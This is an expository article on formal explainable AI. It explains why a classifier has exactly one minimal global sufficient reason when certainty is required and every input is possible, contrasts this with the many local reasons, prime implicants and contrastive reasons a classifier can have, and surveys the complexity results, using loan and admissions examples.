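# How Many Minimal Global Explanations a Classifier Can Have

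## What a minimal global explanation is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Each input is a list of n features, such as the applicant's income, age and existing debt. A trained classifier is a fixed function, f, that takes a value for each feature and returns one class. Many classifiers, including neural networks, are too complicated for a person to tell from the function why it returned a particular class. Researchers in explainable AI try to find those reasons. One branch, formal explainable AI, studies explanations that have a mathematical guarantee.

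A local explanation concerns a single decision, such as one refused loan. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, "regardless of any specific instance" (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025, *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*). Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a loan model that uses age, income and the ratio of debt to income. Income alone may explain one refusal, because the applicant earns less than the model's cut-off and other people with the same income would probably be refused too. Across all applicants, income alone may explain much less, since the model's decisions can depend on the combination of income and debt. Income and debt ratio together then explain the decisions better, because they divide applicants into groups, such as those with high income and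 low debt, within which the model decides consistently.

### Sufficient reasons

The explanations at issue here are sets of features. Let S be such a set and let x be an input. For any second input z, write (x_S; z_rest) for the input that takes its values on S from x and all its other values from z. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call S a local sufficient reason for x if

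f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every input z.

In words: keep the features in S at the values they have in x, change the others in any way at all, and the classifier's answer stays the same. A global sufficient reason is a single set S that passes this test for every input:

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every input x and every input z.

The global condition has an equivalent form that is easier to check. S is a global sufficient reason exactly when any two inputs with the same values on S receive the same class. (If an input w agrees with x on S, then w = (x_S; w_rest), so the definition gives f(w) = f(x). Conversely, x and (x_S; z_rest) agree on S, so they receive the same class.) Two inputs that agree on S but receive different classes are therefore enough to refute a proposed global reason.

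An example from Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, shows how much local and global sufficient reasons can differ. Their college-admissions classifier admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have an earlier application, a high grade average or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. His admission has two local sufficient reasons. One is the exam result and the earlier application, and the other is the exam result and the work experience. Neither pair of features determines the decision for every applicant. For example, if two first-time applicants passed the exam and have no work experience, but only one has high grades, the classifier admits only that one, even though the two match on every feature in both pairs. A global sufficient reason for this classifier has to include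 all four features. It can omit features the classifier ignores, such as whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown.

Greg's reasons also include values: he *passed* the exam and he *has* work experience. A global reason includes only the features, here exam result, application history, grades and work experience, which together determine the decision whatever their values are. Koriche and Bounia also stress that their global explanations are sets of features, not lists of feature values.

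Terminology varies between papers. Darwiche and Hirth reserve "sufficient reason" for sets from which nothing can be removed, while Bassan, Amir and Katz use it for any set that determines the prediction, which is how the term is used here. Others say "abductive explanation". *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) uses "global" for explanations of a single prediction, because their guarantee holds over the entire input space, not just near that input. Here, those are called local sufficient reasons.

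### Two meanings of "minimal"

The set of all n features is a sufficient reason for every classifier and every input, because fixing all the features leaves none to vary. An explanation is informative only if it leaves out some features, and there are two standard ways to require that it leave out as many as possible.

An explanation is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is also an explanation. It is a smallest explanation, or "cardinality-minimal" in the technical papers, if no other explanation has fewer features. Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, since a proper subset that still worked would be smaller. The converse fails, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give a compact example. Let the three features take the values 0 and 1, and let

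f = x1 or (x2 and x3).

At the input (1,1,1) the answer is 1. Fixing x1 = 1 guarantees that answer whatever the values of x2 and x3, so {1} is a local sufficient reason, and a smallest one. Fixing x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 also guarantees it, whatever the value of x1. Fixing only one of these two features is not enough, because setting the other and x1 to 0 changes the answer to 0. So {2,3} is subset-minimal, although it is twice the size of {1}. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) discusses a similar decision based on three tests, S, B and U, where a positive S is one sufficient reason and positive results on both B and U are another.

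Some authors call a subset-minimal explanation "locally minimal". "Locally" here refers to comparing a set only with the sets left after removing one feature, not to explaining a single input. When the answer must be certain, this comparison is enough to establish subset-minimality. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so if any smaller subset of S were sufficient, S with one feature removed would be sufficient too. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, point out that the two notions can differ for local explanations that need only hold with a given probability. A set may then contain a smaller explanation even if removing any one feature leaves a set that is not an explanation. This seems to be rare in practice, at least for decision trees, where they cite earlier experiments in which 99.8% of the explanations computed by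 single removals were subset-minimal.

### A loan rule with three conditions

A small example will serve for most of what follows. A bank asks three yes/no questions about each applicant:

1. Is the applicant's income above the bank's floor?
2. Is the applicant's existing debt below the bank's ceiling?
3. Is the applicant's repayment record clean?

The classifier approves the loan when at least two of the three answers are yes. The answers, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no, give eight possible applicants. For now, we assume that all eight can occur.

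| Applicant | Decision | Subset-minimal local sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | approve | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
| (1,1,0) | approve | {1,2} |
| (1,0,1) | approve | {1,3} |
| (0,1,1) | approve | {2,3} |
| (1,0,0) | refuse | {2,3} |
| (0,1,0) | refuse | {1,3} |
| (0,0,1) | refuse | {1,2} |
| (0,0,0) | refuse | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |

The applicant in the first row meets all three conditions and has three subset-minimal local reasons. Any two yes answers secure the loan, so each pair is sufficient. Each pair is also minimal, because a single yes is not enough if the other two answers are no. Unlike the two reasons in the previous example, these three are the same size, so asking for a smallest explanation does not rule any of them out.

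Each pair appears in four of the eight rows. For instance, {1,2} settles the decision exactly when an applicant's first two answers agree, since two yeses guarantee approval and two noes guarantee refusal. When those answers differ, the decision depends on the third, so {1,2} is not a global sufficient reason. Applicants (1,0,1) and (1,0,0) give the same answers to questions 1 and 2, but the bank approves the first and refuses the second. Applicants (1,1,0) and (1,0,0) rule out {1,3} in the same way, and (1,1,0) and (0,1,0) rule out {2,3}. The single features and the empty set also fail, because each is contained in a pair that fails. The only global sufficient reason for the loan rule is therefore the full set {1,2,3}.

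This outcome illustrates a complaint that Bassan, Huang and Katz make about the strict definition. A global sufficient reason must hold for every input, however odd, so it often includes nearly all the features and tells the reader little. This is one motive for relaxing the definition to require only that the features determine the classifier's output with some chosen probability.

### Why smaller explanations are preferred

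One logical argument for small explanations is that a feature left out of a global sufficient reason never changes any answer. For example, the full list of a lending model's inputs is a valid sufficient reason, but it doesn't show whether the model uses applicants' sex. A smaller sufficient reason that omits sex would show that the model doesn't use it.

The other part concerns readers. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research that says people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. They add that the number of values each feature can take also matters. If k features have c values each, there are c^k combinations to consider, so three yes/no features give 8 combinations and five features with four values each give 1,024.

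Experiments with users support this, though less strongly than the theoretical literature tends to assume. In the studies described in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), longer explanations slowed participants down and lowered their satisfaction, but had much less effect on whether they answered correctly. The follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), separated several kinds of complexity. New concepts could add around 20 seconds to response times and extra length around 10, while repeating variables had no statistically significant effect. A broader review, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), notes that user studies of explanations often give inconsistent results on trust, understanding and task performance. Short explanations therefore seem to save readers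 effort, but it is less clear whether they also lead readers to better conclusions.

### A choice the reader cannot see

A decision can have more than one minimal explanation. The applicant who meets all three of the bank's conditions has three, and a program that explains the decision will normally print only one. Which one it prints can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the order of the features. A standard method, which Bassan, Amir and Katz set out, starts from the full set of features and tries to remove them one at a time, dropping each one whose removal leaves the set sufficient. If it tries income first, it drops income, has to keep the other two, and outputs {2,3} (low debt and a clean record). If it tries the repayment record first, it outputs {1,2} (income and low debt).

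Both outputs are correct and minimal. But an applicant who receives the first might well conclude that income played no part in the decision, while one with identical answers who receives the second would conclude that income was essential. Neither printout shows that another explanation was available.

More is at stake with a global explanation, because the reported set of features is supposed to describe the entire model, and an auditor or regulator may rely on it for every decision the model makes. There is some evidence that the output of such tools can change from run to run. Koriche and Bounia tested a simple greedy method, which builds a global explanation by adding one feature at a time, on nine datasets with five size limits, running it six times for each combination. It returned the same features in all six runs for only 24 of the 45 combinations, so a person who ran the tool once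 could be looking at one of several possible outputs without knowing it. The differences may come from the fresh random samples the method uses in each run, so they do not show that the classifiers had several equally valid explanations.

Sampling noise comes from the method, and a better method can reduce it. The authors' own algorithm, which is slower, returned the same set every time. The problem is harder when a classifier really has several subset-minimal global explanations, because even a flawless tool that prints one of them has to choose, and the reader sees only the one it chose. How many such explanations a classifier can have depends on whether the features must determine its output with certainty, and on which inputs can occur.

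## Why there is exactly one when certainty is required and every input is possible

The loan rule has only one global sufficient reason, the full set {1,2,3}, so that set is also its only minimal one. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan and colleagues prove that every classifier has exactly one subset-minimal global sufficient reason when the features in a reason must determine the prediction with certainty and every combination of feature values is a possible input. By contrast, a single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons. They write out the proof for yes/no features and two classes, but it also works for features with many values, continuous features and any number of classes.

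### The overlap of two global reasons

The proof relies on the fact that if A and B are both global sufficient reasons, then so is A ∩ B, the set of features that belong to both.

As before, it is enough to check that any two inputs x and y that agree on A ∩ B receive the same class. To show this, build a third input, w, out of the other two:

- on the features in A, w has the values of x;
- on the features in B but not in A, w has the values of y;
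- on any remaining features, w can have any values at all.

This hybrid w agrees with x on all of A, so f(w) = f(x). It also agrees with y on all of B, because w takes y's values outside A by construction, and x and y have the same values on A ∩ B. So f(w) = f(y), and therefore f(x) = f(y).

Suppose the bank also records whether the applicant applied online (feature 4) and whether the application arrived on a weekday (feature 5), and its classifier ignores both. Then {1,2,3,4} and {1,2,3,5} are both global sufficient reasons. Take x = (1,1,0,0,0) and y = (1,1,0,1,1), which agree on the first three features. The hybrid (1,1,0,0,1) matches x on {1,2,3,4} and y on {1,2,3,5}, so all three applicants get the same decision.

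At least one minimal reason exists, because the full set of features is sufficient and one can remove features from it until removing any more would make it insufficient. If there were two different minimal reasons, neither would contain the other, so their overlap would be smaller than both. But the overlap would also be a global sufficient reason, so neither of the two would be minimal. There is therefore exactly one.

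Bassan and colleagues show separately that two global reasons must share at least one feature unless the classifier gives every input the same class. This also follows from the hybrid argument. If A and B shared no features, any two inputs would agree on their empty overlap and so receive the same class. The only minimal reason for such a constant classifier is the empty set.

The argument fails for single decisions, as the loan rule shows. For the applicant (1,1,1), both {1,2} and {1,3} are sufficient, but their overlap {1} is not, since the bank refuses (1,0,0). The hybrid of these two applicants is (1,1,0), which matches (1,0,0) on {1,3}. But {1,3} is a sufficient reason for (1,1,1) and not for (1,0,0), so it guarantees the decision only for applicants with a high income and a clean record, and the hybrid has a bad record. The second half of the argument works for a global reason because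 a global reason guarantees the decision for every input.

### Changing one feature at a time

A shorter proof also identifies the unique set. We say that f depends on a feature if some two inputs differ only in that feature and receive different classes. Let R be the set of features f depends on. The global sufficient reasons are exactly the sets that contain R, so R is the only minimal one.

If a set S leaves out a feature in R, two inputs exist that differ only in that feature and receive different classes. These inputs agree on S, so S is not a global sufficient reason.

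For the other direction, suppose S contains R but two inputs x and y agree on S and receive different classes. We can change x into y one feature at a time, altering only the features on which they differ. The class must change at some step. That step alters a single feature, so f depends on that feature and it belongs to R. But x and y agree on S, which contains R, so every altered feature lies outside R. This is a contradiction, so no such x and y exist.

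Under the loan rule, the bank approves applicant (1,1,0) and refuses applicant (0,0,1). We can turn the first into the second by changing one feature at a time. Changing income first gives (0,1,0), which the bank refuses, so the decision depends on income. Changing the repayment record first, then income, then debt gives (1,1,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,1). The decision changes at the last step, so it also depends on debt.

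The smallest set that contains R is R itself, so R is the only minimal global reason. If f depends on r of its n features, it has 2^(n−r) global sufficient reasons, counting all sizes, because each must contain R and may include any of the other n−r features. The bank that records five features has four: {1,2,3}, {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,3,5} and {1,2,3,4,5}.

Computer scientists use the same walk as a search method. In *Distribution-free Junta Testing*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) study how to recognise k-juntas, functions that depend on at most k of their variables, by querying the function on chosen inputs. Given two inputs with different answers, their method queries an input halfway along the path between them. The answer there must differ from the answer at one or both ends, so the method can continue with a half of the path whose ends have different answers. Repeating this finds a relevant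 variable in about log₂ n queries for n variables, or roughly ten for 1,000. *Testing Unateness Nearly Optimally* (2019) uses the same binary search, with the variables changed in a chosen order.

The simpler of the two testers that Chen and colleagues describe builds up a list of relevant variables. In each round it draws an input at random and flips a random selection of the variables not yet on the list. If the answer changes, it searches for a new relevant variable. Every variable on the list certainly belongs to R, but the list may not contain all of R. When the tester stops finding new variables, that is good evidence only that f is close to a function of the variables on the list. The tester can miss a feature that matters for very few inputs.

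The walk also reveals a slip in an example from Bassan and colleagues. They show that a global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every local contrastive reason, which is a set of features whose values can be changed so that the answer for some input changes. In their example, a classifier's contrastive reasons are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, and they name {2,4} as the smallest set that shares a feature with all three. But {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} also do this and are no larger, so the classifier would have four smallest global reasons, which their own theorem rules out. The theorem is unaffected, because no classifier on the full input space can have this list. If changing features 1 and 2 together alters an answer, then changing one of them alone alters the answer for some input, so {1} or {2} must be on the list too.

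The hybrid in the first proof and the intermediate steps in the second are inputs that may never have come up in practice. If some of those inputs are impossible, neither proof works.

### Consequences for features and for deletion order

The order in which the deletion method tries the features doesn't affect which global explanation it finds, although it did determine which pair the method printed for the applicant (1,1,1). Removing a feature fails exactly when the feature belongs to R, whichever features have already been removed, so every order ends at R. The features could even be tested in parallel.

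Every global sufficient reason contains R, so R is the only subset-minimal one and also the one with the fewest features. Finding the smallest global explanation therefore doesn't require searching through combinations of features, which accounts for most of the reduction in computation described below.

Bassan and colleagues call a feature necessary for an input if it belongs to every local sufficient reason for that input. They prove that this happens exactly when changing that feature alone can change the answer. They call a feature redundant for an input if removing it from any local sufficient reason leaves the reason sufficient. For a single input, a feature can be neither necessary nor redundant. Income is neither for the applicant (1,1,1), since it appears in {1,2} and {1,3} but not in {2,3}.

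Every feature is either necessary for at least one input or redundant for all of them. The features in R are the necessary ones. Income, for example, is necessary for (1,1,0) because the bank would refuse that applicant if income fell below the floor. Changing a feature outside R never changes the answer, so a sufficient reason stays sufficient when that feature is removed.

This makes the unique set useful for checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic such as sex. Darwiche and Hirth call a classifier biased if changing protected features alone would alter at least one decision. On the full input space, this is true exactly when R contains a protected feature. Because there is only one minimal set, the result doesn't depend on which tool produced the explanation. However, a lender's model that ignores sex but uses a close proxy for it, such as occupation, would pass this test.

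### What uniqueness does to computational cost

Bassan and colleagues use the theorem to compare the difficulty of local and global explanation. They ask whether, given a classifier and a number k, there is a sufficient reason with at most k features. The difficulty of this problem depends on the type of model.

The results refer to four complexity classes. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. "Complete" problems are the hardest in their class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete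 problems are harder still.

| Model | Smallest local reason | Smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Free binary decision diagram | NP-complete | polynomial (but see below) |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear classifier | polynomial | coNP-complete |

The local column comes from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), and the global column from Bassan, Amir and Katz.

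A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. To check whether S is a global sufficient reason, the algorithm compares every pair of leaves with different classes. S fails if the paths to any such pair never require different values of a feature in S, because two inputs can then agree on S and still get different classes. A tree with 100 leaves has fewer than 5,000 pairs, and the deletion method repeats the check once per feature. Checking a single candidate is also easy in the local case, but the local problem is hard because there may be exponentially many candidates to compare. Uniqueness removes that search in the global case.

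Free binary decision diagrams generalise decision trees by letting branches merge again, provided no path tests the same feature twice. The polynomial result is doubtful for these diagrams because the published algorithm compares pairs of paths. A tree has one path to each leaf, but a diagram whose branches merge can have exponentially many. Any polynomial algorithm that found the global reason for every such diagram would also decide in polynomial time whether two diagrams are equivalent. This is because any two diagrams can be joined under a new feature that selects which one to use, and the combined classifier depends on that feature exactly when the two compute different functions. Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, report that researchers had studied this equivalence problem intensively without finding a deterministic polynomial algorithm. A randomised one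 does exist, so the global reason can still be found in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

**Neural networks.** The local problem is hard because there are exponentially many candidate sets and checking even one of them is coNP-complete. In the global problem, uniqueness removes the need to search through candidate sets. To prove that no global reason has k or fewer features, it is enough to list k + 1 features and give, for each, two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different classes. This list is a short certificate for a "no" answer, so the problem is in coNP. The whole set can be found with n calls to a neural network verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, though each call can be very slow on a large network.

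For linear classifiers, the comparison goes the other way. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. For one input, it is easy to see how far each feature pushes the total towards the decision, so one only has to test whether the k most important features are sufficient. A global reason has to hold for every input, so there is no fixed total to work with.

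Bassan and colleagues prove the hardness with the subset-sum problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a given list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a target T. They use the numbers as the weights of yes/no features, add one more feature with weight ½, and set the threshold at T + ¼. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and T = 11, the features with weights 3 and 8 total 11, just under the threshold of 11.25. The extra feature raises the total to 11.5, just over the threshold, so the decision depends on it. If T = 10 instead, no selection adds up to 10, so the extra ½ never moves the total past 10.25. In general, the extra feature belongs to the global reason exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution. When it does, every other feature belongs too, so it is hard even to tell whether the smallest global reason leaves any feature out.

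This hardness result applies only to classifiers whose weights have many digits, because subset-sum is easy when the numbers are small. It also depends on the features being discrete. Bassan and colleagues state that it carries over to continuous features, but that seems to be a mistake. If each feature can take any value in an interval and the classifier doesn't always give the same answer, some input lies exactly on the threshold, where changing any feature with a nonzero weight can change the class. The global reason is therefore the set of features with nonzero weights, which can be read directly from the model.

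All these classifications describe the worst case, so they don't predict how long it will take to answer a question about a particular model. For networks, the global version of a question can also be harder than the version about one input. Checking whether a yes/no feature is necessary for one input takes two runs of the network, while checking whether it is necessary for every input is coNP-complete.

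### Why the unique set is often too large to help

The unique set has to contain every feature that ever changes an answer. This is why Bassan and colleagues complain in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that strict global reasons give the reader little information.

The standard for leaving a feature out is strict. With 30 yes/no features there are about 1.07 billion inputs, and for each feature about 537 million pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the classifier gives different answers for just one of those pairs, the feature stays in the explanation, which doesn't distinguish it from a feature that decides half of all cases. A classifier that assigned a class to each input by coin toss would almost never have a redundant feature. With five features, the chance that a given one is redundant is 1 in 65,536, and with ten it is about 1 in 10^154.

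Some trained classifiers have much smaller explanations than random ones. A decision tree that tests six of its 40 features has a global reason with at most six features, and fewer if some of the tests don't affect the final class. Models that combine all their inputs numerically, as linear classifiers and neural networks usually do, rarely ignore a feature completely, so their unique explanation often includes nearly every input.

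## Deterministic explanations that are not unique: single decisions, rules for a class, and sets that change the answer

Besides global sufficient reasons, researchers study reasons for a single decision, rules that guarantee a class, and sets of features that can change the answer. These explanations also require certainty and assume that every combination of feature values can occur, but a classifier can have huge numbers of them. Several papers call them "global" too, so readers can easily mistake a count of one kind for a count of another.

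### Reasons for a single decision

The applicant who answers yes to all three of the bank's questions has three minimal local reasons. Bassan and colleagues show how fast this number can grow with the number of features. Their classifier has n yes/no features and returns 1 when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of them (half of n, rounded down) are 1. If every feature of an input is 1, fixing any ⌊n/2⌋ of them guarantees the answer, because they are enough to reach the threshold. Fixing fewer does not, because all the others could be 0. So the minimal reasons are exactly the sets of ⌊n/2⌋ features. There are C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) such sets, the number of ways to choose ⌊n/2⌋ items from n.

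This number grows in proportion to 2^n/√n. It is 252 for ten features and 352,716 for 21. By Sperner's theorem, no input can have more. Each of these reasons is also a smallest explanation. For odd n, a strict majority rule like the bank's gives the same count. The only global sufficient reason for these classifiers is the full set of features, since changing any one feature can change the classification.

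Decision trees are simple and readable, but even a small one can give one input exponentially many smallest reasons, as Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*. A tree of the size they describe has m pairs of yes/no features, (a₁, b₁) to (aₘ, bₘ), and one extra feature, c. It tests a₁, a₂ and so on as long as the answers are yes. At the first no, say at a₃, it tests the partner b₃ and returns that answer as the class. If every a is yes, it tests c and returns that answer.

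Take the input with yes everywhere. The tree returns no only if c is no or both members of some pair are no. A sufficient reason must therefore contain c and at least one feature from each pair, and a smallest reason contains exactly one from each. With two choices per pair, there are 2^m smallest reasons. With ten pairs, the tree has 21 features and 43 nodes, and this input has 1,024 smallest reasons.

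Large counts also occur in trees trained on real data. Audemard and colleagues trained ten trees on each of 90 public datasets and explained up to 100 inputs per tree. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal reasons, some of which had few pixels in common. Keeping only the smallest reasons greatly reduced the number. For trees that distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, the median input had 14,849,376 minimal reasons but only 32 of the smallest size. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, the medians were 16 and 2.

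### Rules that guarantee a class

A bank could also explain its classifier with rules such as "anyone with a high income and low debt gets a loan". A rule like this fixes the values of some features and guarantees a class for every input with those values. It doesn't refer to any particular applicant, so it is global in one sense, but it covers only the applicants who fit it.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, call a minimal rule of this kind an "absolute explanation". Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, use "global abductive explanation" for any such rule, minimal or not. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, use "global sufficient reason" for a condition that guarantees one class. They point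 out that Bassan's notion of the same name is "fundamentally different", which makes this the most confusing of the three names.

In logic, a rule that fixes feature values and guarantees a class is an implicant of that class. It is a prime implicant if dropping any of its requirements would break the guarantee. The loan rule has six prime implicants, three for each class:

| Guarantees approval | Guarantees refusal |
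|---|---|
| high income, low debt | low income, high debt |
| high income, clean record | low income, bad record |
| low debt, clean record | high debt, bad record |

Each rule covers two of the eight possible applicants. A minimal local reason for an input is the set of features, without their values, in a prime implicant that fits the input. For example, applicant (1,1,0) fits only "high income, low debt", so its minimal local reason is {1,2}.

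The prime implicants also determine the unique global reason, because a feature belongs to that reason exactly when at least one prime implicant mentions it. Suppose a prime implicant mentions income. Without that requirement, the rule would no longer guarantee its class, so some input meets all the other requirements but gets a different class. Changing only that input's income to the required value gives it the rule's class, so the classifier depends on income. Conversely, if two inputs differ only in income and get different classes, any rule that covers the first must mention income, or it would cover the second as well. The prime implicants contain more detail than the global reason because they also show which values lead to which class.

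Rules for different classes must contradict each other on at least one feature. Otherwise some input would fit both rules and receive two classes. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts whether a diner will wait for a table. There are two minimal rules for waiting:

- the restaurant has some customers but isn't full, and the expected wait is no more than an hour;
- it is the weekend, the restaurant isn't in the top price band, and the expected wait is no more than an hour.

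There are three minimal rules for leaving. One requires only an expected wait of more than an hour, which contradicts both rules for waiting. Either list is enough to work out the other, because the minimal rules for leaving are the minimal consistent sets of requirements that contradict every rule for waiting, and vice versa.

### How many prime implicants there can be

With n yes/no features there are 3^n possible rules, because a rule can require yes, require no or leave the feature out. Chandra and Markowsky (1978), in *On the Number of Prime Implicants*, prove that a class has at most about 3^n/√n prime implicants and that some classifiers have about 3^n/n, both up to a constant factor. The upper bound holds because no prime implicant contains another. The largest families of rules with this property consist of all the rules with the same number of requirements, roughly 2n/3, and contain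 about 3^n/√n rules.

*On the complexity of detecting hazards* (Komarath and Saurabh, 2020) describes the classifier behind the lower bound. For n divisible by three, it returns 1 when at least a third of the features are 1 and at least a third are 0. A prime implicant for class 1 fixes one third of the features at 1 and another third at 0, and leaves the rest free. With three features, the classifier returns 1 unless all three values are the same. It then has six prime implicants for class 1, twice as many as the loan rule has for approval. With 21 features, it has 399,072,960.

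Exact maximums are known only for very small n. *Maximal number of prime implicants of a Boolean function of n variables* (Sloane) lists 1, 2, 6, 13, 32 and 92 for one to six features. The classifier just described reaches 90 with six features, so it isn't quite optimal. *Maximum number of prime implicants of a symmetric function* (Knuth, 2005) gives the best counts for classifiers that depend only on how many features are 1. The count for 21 features is 399,479,982, and many people have conjectured that no other classifier does better. The general lower and upper bounds still differed by a factor of order √n as of *Properties of Boolean functions with the extremal number of prime implicants* (Chukhrov, 2022).

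Simple classifiers can also have many prime implicants. Suppose a classifier returns 1 exactly when an input meets every item on a list, and each item offers at most k ways to meet it, such as "high income or low debt". Such a list is a k-CNF formula. *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014) constructs examples by splitting the features into blocks of k and applying Chandra and Markowsky's classifier to each block. With k = 3 and 21 features, there are seven blocks, and the classifier returns 1 when no block has three identical values. Each block has six prime implicants, and a prime implicant of the whole classifier combines one from each block, so there are 6^7 = 279,936 of them, although the list has only 14 items. *A Generalization of the Satisfiability Coding Lemma and Its Applications* (Mossé, Sha and Tan, 2022) proves a nearly matching upper limit of n·3^(n(1−Ω(1/k)))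 for n features, where Ω(1/k) is at least some constant times 1/k. For a fixed k, this limit is exponentially smaller than the general maximum but still exponential in n.

A short list of sufficient rules gives a much tighter limit. Chandra and Markowsky show that if k such rules together cover every input in a class, the class has at most 2^k prime implicants, however many features there are.

### Conditions that compare features

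Rules that only fix values can be clumsy. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro's 2026 paper therefore uses a language in which a condition can also require two features to be equal or different. In their example, a bank records whether an applicant has stable employment (v1), a high income (v2), existing debt (v3) and a good credit history (v4). The condition

v1 = 1 and v3 = v4

guarantees approval to anyone in stable employment who has debt and a good credit history, or no debt and a poor one. Expressing this with fixed values alone would take two rules.

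Calautti and colleagues look for maximal conditions, since a condition that covers more inputs is more informative. Among the conditions that guarantee a given class, one is maximal by inclusion if no other covers all the same inputs and more, and maximal by number if no other covers more inputs in total.

The richer language doesn't restore uniqueness, and for the loan rule it doubles the number of explanations. The number of inputs a consistent condition covers is always a power of two, and no condition covers exactly the four approved applicants, so the best conditions for approval cover two each. These are the three approval rules in the table and three new conditions, such as "high income, and exactly one of low debt and a clean record". Counting equivalent conditions once, approval therefore has six maximal conditions, and so does refusal.

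The 2026 paper also classifies how hard it is to check conditions. In the table below, L is the class of problems solvable with very little working memory. All of them can also be solved in polynomial time. Π₂ᵖ is Σ₂ᵖ with the yes and no answers swapped. Entries with "in" give only an upper limit on the difficulty.

| Question | Linear classifier | Free binary decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
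| Does the condition guarantee the class? | in L | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is it maximal by number? | in L | in Π₂ᵖ | in Π₂ᵖ, NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Is it maximal by inclusion? | in coNP | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

The linear column shows that the difficulty of checking an explanation depends on how it is defined. For linear classifiers, checking whether a set of features is a global sufficient reason in Bassan's sense is coNP-complete, while checking a condition for a class is easy. One can check a rule that fixes values by setting each free feature to the value that moves the total furthest from the class, then seeing whether the total crosses the threshold. If the condition requires two features to be equal, one can add their weights and treat them as a single feature.

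If a rule only fixes feature values, one can check it on a decision diagram by deleting the branches it excludes and looking for a remaining path to the wrong class. Comparisons between features make the check hard. To show this, Calautti and colleagues take a logical formula and give each occurrence of a variable its own feature. No feature occurs twice, so a small diagram can represent the result. They then add the condition that all copies of a variable are equal. This condition guarantees the answer 0 exactly when the original formula can never be true, and checking that is coNP-complete.

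Minimal explanations are unique when they state necessary conditions instead of sufficient ones. Calautti and colleagues (2025) define a global necessary reason as a condition that every input in a class meets. If two conditions are necessary, requiring both is necessary too, so all minimal necessary reasons cover the same inputs and differ only in wording. For the college-admissions classifier described earlier, the minimal necessary reason for admission is a pass in the entrance exam. For loan approval it is the empty condition, because no condition the language can express holds for all four approved applicants and excludes anyone else. Sufficient rules don't combine this way. "High income, low debt" and "high income, clean record" both guarantee approval, but their shared requirement, a high income, does not.

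### Sets that change the answer

A local contrastive reason concerns one input. Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a global contrastive reason if, for every input, changing the values of those features can change the answer. The new values may differ between inputs.

For the loan rule, {1,2} is a global contrastive reason. Whatever the applicant's repayment record, two yeses on income and debt lead to approval and two noes lead to refusal, so someone who could falsify both answers could reverse any decision. Falsifying income alone is not always enough, since the bank approves an applicant with low debt and a clean record whatever their income. The same argument applies to the other features and pairs, so the loan rule has exactly three minimal global contrastive reasons: {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. Their intersections contain at most one feature, so none of them is a global contrastive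 reason.

The global contrastive reasons are the sets that share at least one feature with every local sufficient reason of every input. A set S fails to be a global contrastive reason exactly when, for some input, the features outside S determine the answer, which means they contain a local sufficient reason that shares nothing with S. A lemma in the appendix to Bassan and colleagues' paper swaps local sufficient and local contrastive reasons. As printed, it would wrongly make {1,2} a global sufficient reason for the loan rule, because {1,2} shares a feature with every sufficient pair. The theorems in the main text state the relationship correctly.

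The number of minimal global contrastive reasons can also be exponential. For example, under a strict majority rule with an odd number of features, n, setting any (n+1)/2 features all to yes or all to no forces that answer. No smaller set can guarantee a no, because the remaining features form a majority and could all be yes. The minimal global contrastive reasons are therefore all the sets of (n+1)/2 features, and there are 352,716 of them for n = 21.

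A single input can have far fewer minimal contrastive reasons than sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues show that, for a decision tree, an algorithm can list all the minimal contrastive reasons in polynomial time, because each comes from a leaf with the opposite class. There are therefore at most as many as the tree has leaves. In the tree with ten pairs, the all-yes input has 11 minimal contrastive reasons (the ten pairs and {c}) and 1,024 smallest sufficient reasons.

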